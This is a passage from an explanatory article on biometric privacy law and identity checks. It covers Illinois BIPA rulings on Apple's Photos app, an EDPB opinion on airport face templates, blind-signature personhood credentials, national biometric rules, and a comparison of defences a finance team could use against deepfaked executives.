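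The Seventh Circuit followed *Barnett v. Apple*, a 2022 Illinois appellate decision about the fingerprint and face recognition that unlock Apple devices. The state court held that users capture their own biometrics with a tool that Apple supplies. Users could also turn the feature off and delete the data, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Apple kept copies on its servers. In *Illinois Appellate Court Affirms Dismissal Of BIPA Class Action Lawsuit*, Duane Morris expected the decision to help other companies whose users control their own data. The Seventh Circuit preferred this reasoning to that of *Hazlitt v. Apple*, in which an Illinois federal judge let a suit over Apple's Photos app proceed in 2021 because Apple allegedly had complete control over data on users' devices.

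The Photos suit still went ahead. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel certified three classes of users in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026), and the Seventh Circuit declined in late July to hear Apple's appeal. Up to 6.5 million people could seek damages, according to Young's *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (2026). Like Samsung's app, Photos computes a template for each face it finds, but Apple's templates demonstrably leave the device. Since 2017 Apple has synced photos and associated data between a user's devices through iCloud, which runs on Apple's servers.

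At a hearing in August, Apple argued that the data is fully encrypted once it leaves the device (Swift, 2026, *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case*). Apple says it can't read the data, doesn't know who appears in anybody's albums and couldn't rebuild a face from the data. The plaintiffs' lawyer called using a face to unlock an iPhone "fundamentally different" from the Photos app.

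On 30 September, Judge Rosenstengel refused either to end the case or to find Apple liable without a trial. She treated the power to lock, move or delete synced data as control, even if Apple can't read it (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). Nobody disputes that Apple had no written retention policy for the feature and did not ask Illinois users for written consent. She left for trial whether the templates count as face scans under the Act, whether they could identify someone, and who controls the copies that never leave a user's device. She removed only the claims that rested on cropped pictures of faces.

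The cases differ partly in what the companies' products do and partly in timing. The Samsung users lost on the wording of their complaint, before they could demand internal documents, while the judge in the Apple case had expert reports and testimony. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged that ordinary users may struggle to find out how a company's software works, but it still required them to give a plausible account.

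Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) recommends that companies selling verification checks have their software create and store biometric data only on the user's device, send none of it to any server, and leave the company unable to access, modify or use it. Letting users disable the feature and delete the data further reduces the legal risk. Syncing passkeys between devices need not conflict with these recommendations, because it copies a key rather than biometric data.

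Company phones are a harder case because employers can often lock or erase them remotely. Under Rosenstengel's reasoning, a plaintiff could argue that this gives the employer control over a face template on the phone. The argument may well fail, since erasing a whole phone is very different from managing the face data on it. An employer can avoid the issue by offering a PIN or a security key instead of a face scan, which it has good reasons to do anyway.

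### Four ways to store an airport passenger's face

European regulators reached a similar view of storage. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024), requested by the French regulator, examines systems that let airport passengers use their faces at security, baggage drop-off, boarding and lounges. It compares four ways of storing the face templates.

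| Where the template is | Who can unlock it | How the system matches | EDPB's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's phone, or printed on paper | The passenger presents it, and the airport decrypts it for the match | One-to-one | Acceptable in principle, with safeguards |
| In an airport database | Only the passenger holds the key | One-to-one | Acceptable in principle, if the airport can justify how long it keeps the data |
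| In an airport database, typically for 48 hours | The airport | Search of the database | Incompatible with the GDPR |
| In the cloud, for as long as the passenger has an airline account | The airline or its cloud provider | Search of the database | Incompatible with the GDPR |

The EDPB rejected two of the three databases, although all three are encrypted. Its decision depended on who held the key and whether the passenger took part each time. In the first design, she shows a QR code containing her template to a machine with a camera, and the system deletes her data shortly after the match. The code also works as a second factor, because a lookalike cannot pass without it. This differs slightly from on-device matching, since her phone stores the template but the airport's machine does the comparison.

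The opinion covers passengers, not staff. It does not decide whether passengers' consent is valid, but it says that even explicit consent would not excuse an airport from showing that the system is necessary and proportionate. Under the opinion, an airport might justify a face match by showing that it is faster than a person comparing a passport with a boarding pass, but not if nobody currently checks passports at that point. A company would have the same difficulty justifying a face match for a weekly meeting that has never needed an identity check.

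Its safeguards also protect people who have not agreed. The machine should start filming only after a consenting passenger takes some action, and the airport should arrange cameras and queues to keep bystanders out of the frame. Anyone who refuses, can't use the system or is falsely rejected should have a workable alternative, and no passenger should be worse off for refusing.

### How a personhood credential hides its holder

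Some services only need to know that a user is a person, not who the user is. For an open support group or a comment forum, a personhood credential would keep out a flood of automated accounts without creating a list of members. Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, base the idea on AI's inability to pass as a person in the physical world or forge strong cryptography. A tax authority, for example, could give a credential to everyone with a tax number without being able to trace how they used it.

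That sounds contradictory, because the authority knows exactly whom it gave the credentials to. The usual solution is a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the 1980s for payments. The holder's software picks a random number $m$ as the token and disguises it with a second random number, $r$. The issuer has a public key $(e, N)$ and a secret number $d$. It signs the disguised token without seeing the original, and the software then removes the disguise:

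$$(m \, r^e)^d = m^d \, r \pmod{N}$$

Dividing by $r$ leaves $m^d$, a valid signature on the token. The notation means that everyone works with remainders after dividing by $N$.

Real keys have hundreds of digits, but small numbers show the steps. Let $N = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$. The software picks the token 5 and the disguise 2. It computes $5 \times 2^3 = 40$, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33, and sends 7 to the issuer. The issuer computes $7^7 = 823{,}543$, which leaves 28, and sends that back. The software divides 28 by 2 and gets 14. Later it shows a website the pair 5 and 14. The website checks that $14^3 = 2{,}744$ leaves a remainder of 5, which confirms that the signature is genuine. The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the website has seen 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they can't match the two, because for any other token there is a disguise that would also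 have produced 7.

Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes a way to do this with the digital identity wallets that EU countries have to offer residents free of charge:

1. The wallet shows an issuer that it holds a state-issued identity credential, without disclosing a name or any other attribute.
2. The issuer signs a limited number of blind tokens.
3. A website that wants only human visitors asks the browser for a token and lists the issuers it trusts.
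4. The browser spends one token, and the website checks the signature itself without contacting the issuer.

From 24 December 2026, any service that requests credentials directly from a wallet must register. In Porcelli's design, only the issuer registers, and websites have no contact with the wallet. A website can check that a token is valid and came from an issuer it trusts. It still receives the visitor's network address unless she hides it, for instance with the Tor browser.

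The token does not prove that the person is at the keyboard. Porcelli deliberately lets people send programs to browse on their behalf, within their own quota.

### Issuers, exclusion and rented tokens

A personhood credential gives its issuer power over the people who need it. If the issuer refuses someone or goes out of business, that person can be shut out of every site that relies on the credential. If the state provides both the identity document and the tokens, one body decides who counts as a person online. Blind signing protects the holder only if the issuer uses the same key for everybody. An issuer that secretly signed one person's tokens with a unique key could recognise those tokens wherever they were used, so an outsider has to check the issuer's keys.

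Having more issuers would spread the power but weaken the limit on duplicates. If a website accepts five issuers and each gives a person one token, she can appear as five people. In *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a user study, three participants wanted a single issuer, and one of them suggested the government, saying third parties would complicate matters. Three others wanted several issuers, so that each could notice if another misused data. One of these three liked the idea of all the issuers keeping the same information in sync. That would protect against one issuer lying, but it would give thieves more places to steal from.

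Credentials based on identity documents exclude people who have none. In the EU scheme, a migrant without papers would have no wallet to present. World's iris scans avoid that problem, but they require a trip to an Orb, and people who object to the scan have no other way to get World's strongest credential. A website that requires a credential therefore needs another way to admit people without one, such as letting an existing member vouch for them.

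People can also lend or sell their tokens. Porcelli cites Idena, a network that verified its users were human through tests they all took at the same time. Some users rented their keys to operators who controlled many accounts. By 2010 people were solving CAPTCHA puzzles for as little as a dollar per thousand. A credential can't prevent such deals, but it can limit their scale. If each person gets one token per site, a campaign with 10,000 fake accounts on a site has to rent tokens from 10,000 people, which would cost $50,000 at a hypothetical price of $5 each, but someone infiltrating a single support group needs only one token.

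Expelling that person is hard too. Porcelli's tokens do not let a website recognise a returning visitor, so a harasser can come back as long as he has tokens left. A pseudonym that stays the same on one site but differs on every other would let a group ban him without learning his name. Porcelli prefers that design but says it can't be deployed yet.

### What happens to people who refuse or fail

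Three sets of rules published in 2025 treat refusals differently. NIST, the US standards agency, revised the digital identity guidelines that federal agencies follow. Canada's privacy commissioner issued guidance on how existing privacy law applies to biometrics. New Zealand's privacy commissioner issued the binding Biometric Processing Privacy Code, which took effect that November, with an August 2026 compliance deadline for organisations already using biometrics.

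| Rules | Test before using biometrics | People who refuse or fail |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | How strong a check the risk calls for | Must always have a way to log in without biometrics; can prove their identity without automated face matching, except at the highest level |
| Canada | Real need, effectiveness, no less intrusive means, proportionality | Should have an alternative, unless the biometric is essential to the service |
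| New Zealand | Effectiveness, no lower-risk alternative, safeguards, proportionality | Must learn whether an alternative exists |

NIST's guidelines are the most useful for someone whose face the software doesn't recognise. They treat a biometric as one part of a login that also needs a physical device, so a biometric never has to be the only way in. They also recommend comparing faces on the user's device instead of on a central server. But they do not address whether an agency that has decided the risk calls for a strong check should use face recognition at all.

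New Zealand's code requires an organisation to show that its system is effective and that nothing with less privacy risk would achieve the same purpose, even if people have agreed to the system's use. Serco's attendance machines would probably have failed this test, since swipe cards might have worked. The code also lets organisations run a trial of a system before proving it effective, which suits deepfake detectors, whose accuracy in real meetings is uncertain. But once a system has passed, the code does not guarantee an alternative to everyone who objects.

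Canada's guidance combines the two approaches and favours letting individuals keep their own templates. Its weakness is that the federal law behind it covers customers of most businesses but only some employees, such as those of banks, airlines and phone companies. Many other workers depend on provincial law.

A good design needs both a necessity test and a guaranteed alternative, because they protect against different failures. A necessity test would have spared staff at the Queensland sawmill their fingerprint scans. An alternative protects someone like Pa Edrissa Manjang, who agreed to a check with a defensible purpose and kept failing it. The alternative has to be as hard to fool as the check it replaces, or impostors will choose it.

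### A finance team that approves large transfers

Suppose a company makes 100 large transfers a month and discusses each one on a half-hour video call with four people. It is considering three ways to stop a fake executive.

In the first design, a central server matches every participant's face every five minutes. Six checks for each of four people on 100 calls makes 2,400 checks a month. In the second, the executive who authorises a transfer approves it on her own phone, which checks her face locally and signs the amount and the payee. In the third, one employee rings the executive back on a number from the directory, and a second approver separately confirms the details with her. The table is based on two assumptions: software wrongly rejects genuine people in 1% of checks, and the team can't reach the executive promptly for 5% of transfers.

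| Design | Protection | Data held | Genuine people wrongly challenged, per month | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous face matching on a central server | Catches strangers, and fakes that fail the match, in meetings the company hosts | Templates of all participants, a log of their attendance, perhaps footage | About 24 | None without missing the call |
| On-device check at approval | Stops anyone without the executive's phone, whatever the video shows | Public keys and a log of approvals | About 1 | She can use a PIN or security key instead |
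| Call-back with two approvers | Stops anyone who does not control the executive's phone line | A directory and a call log | None by software; about 5 delayed payments | She has no biometric to refuse, but must take the calls |

Continuous matching does worst against the fraud that prompted the purchase. An impostor who sends his own meeting link avoids it, because the server monitors only the company's meetings. Inside those meetings, a good live deepfake of the executive is designed to match her face, so the system depends on its liveness test to catch it. Most of the 24 rejections would probably fall on the same one or two people. Under the EDPB's reasoning or New Zealand's code, the company would also struggle to explain why the other two designs would not be enough.

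The on-device check is stronger because the payment requires a signature from the real executive's phone, however convincing the fake one looks on video. If her biometric template stays on her phone, where the company can't access it, federal courts in Illinois would probably find that BIPA doesn't cover the check, although the firm could still easily ask her for a release. The check fails if she approves a bogus invoice in good faith, or if a thief has both her phone and her PIN.

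Call-backs need no new technology, and the conversation gives the executive a chance to say that the invoice looks odd. If each of the two calls lasts five minutes, though, 100 transfers a month take callers about 17 hours. At 10,000 transfers, the calls would take almost 1,700 hours, and staff would soon start skipping them. Call-backs also depend on junior employees insisting on the procedure with someone who sounds like their boss and says the deal is secret.

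For this team, call-backs with two approvers are the best place to start. The company could add the on-device signature for its largest payments, so a thief would need to hijack both the executive's phone number and the phone itself. A firm with thousands of payments would do better to use the signature routinely and call-backs only for new payees and unusual amounts. Continuous matching might make sense for a remote contractor whom nobody has met and who has a sensitive job, if surprise checks had already raised doubts.

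When the executive's face check fails, she should use a security key. If she has lost the key, the payment should wait until both approvers have reached her. This will delay some genuine payments, but if the company made an exception for urgent ones, impostors would avoid the wait by claiming urgency.
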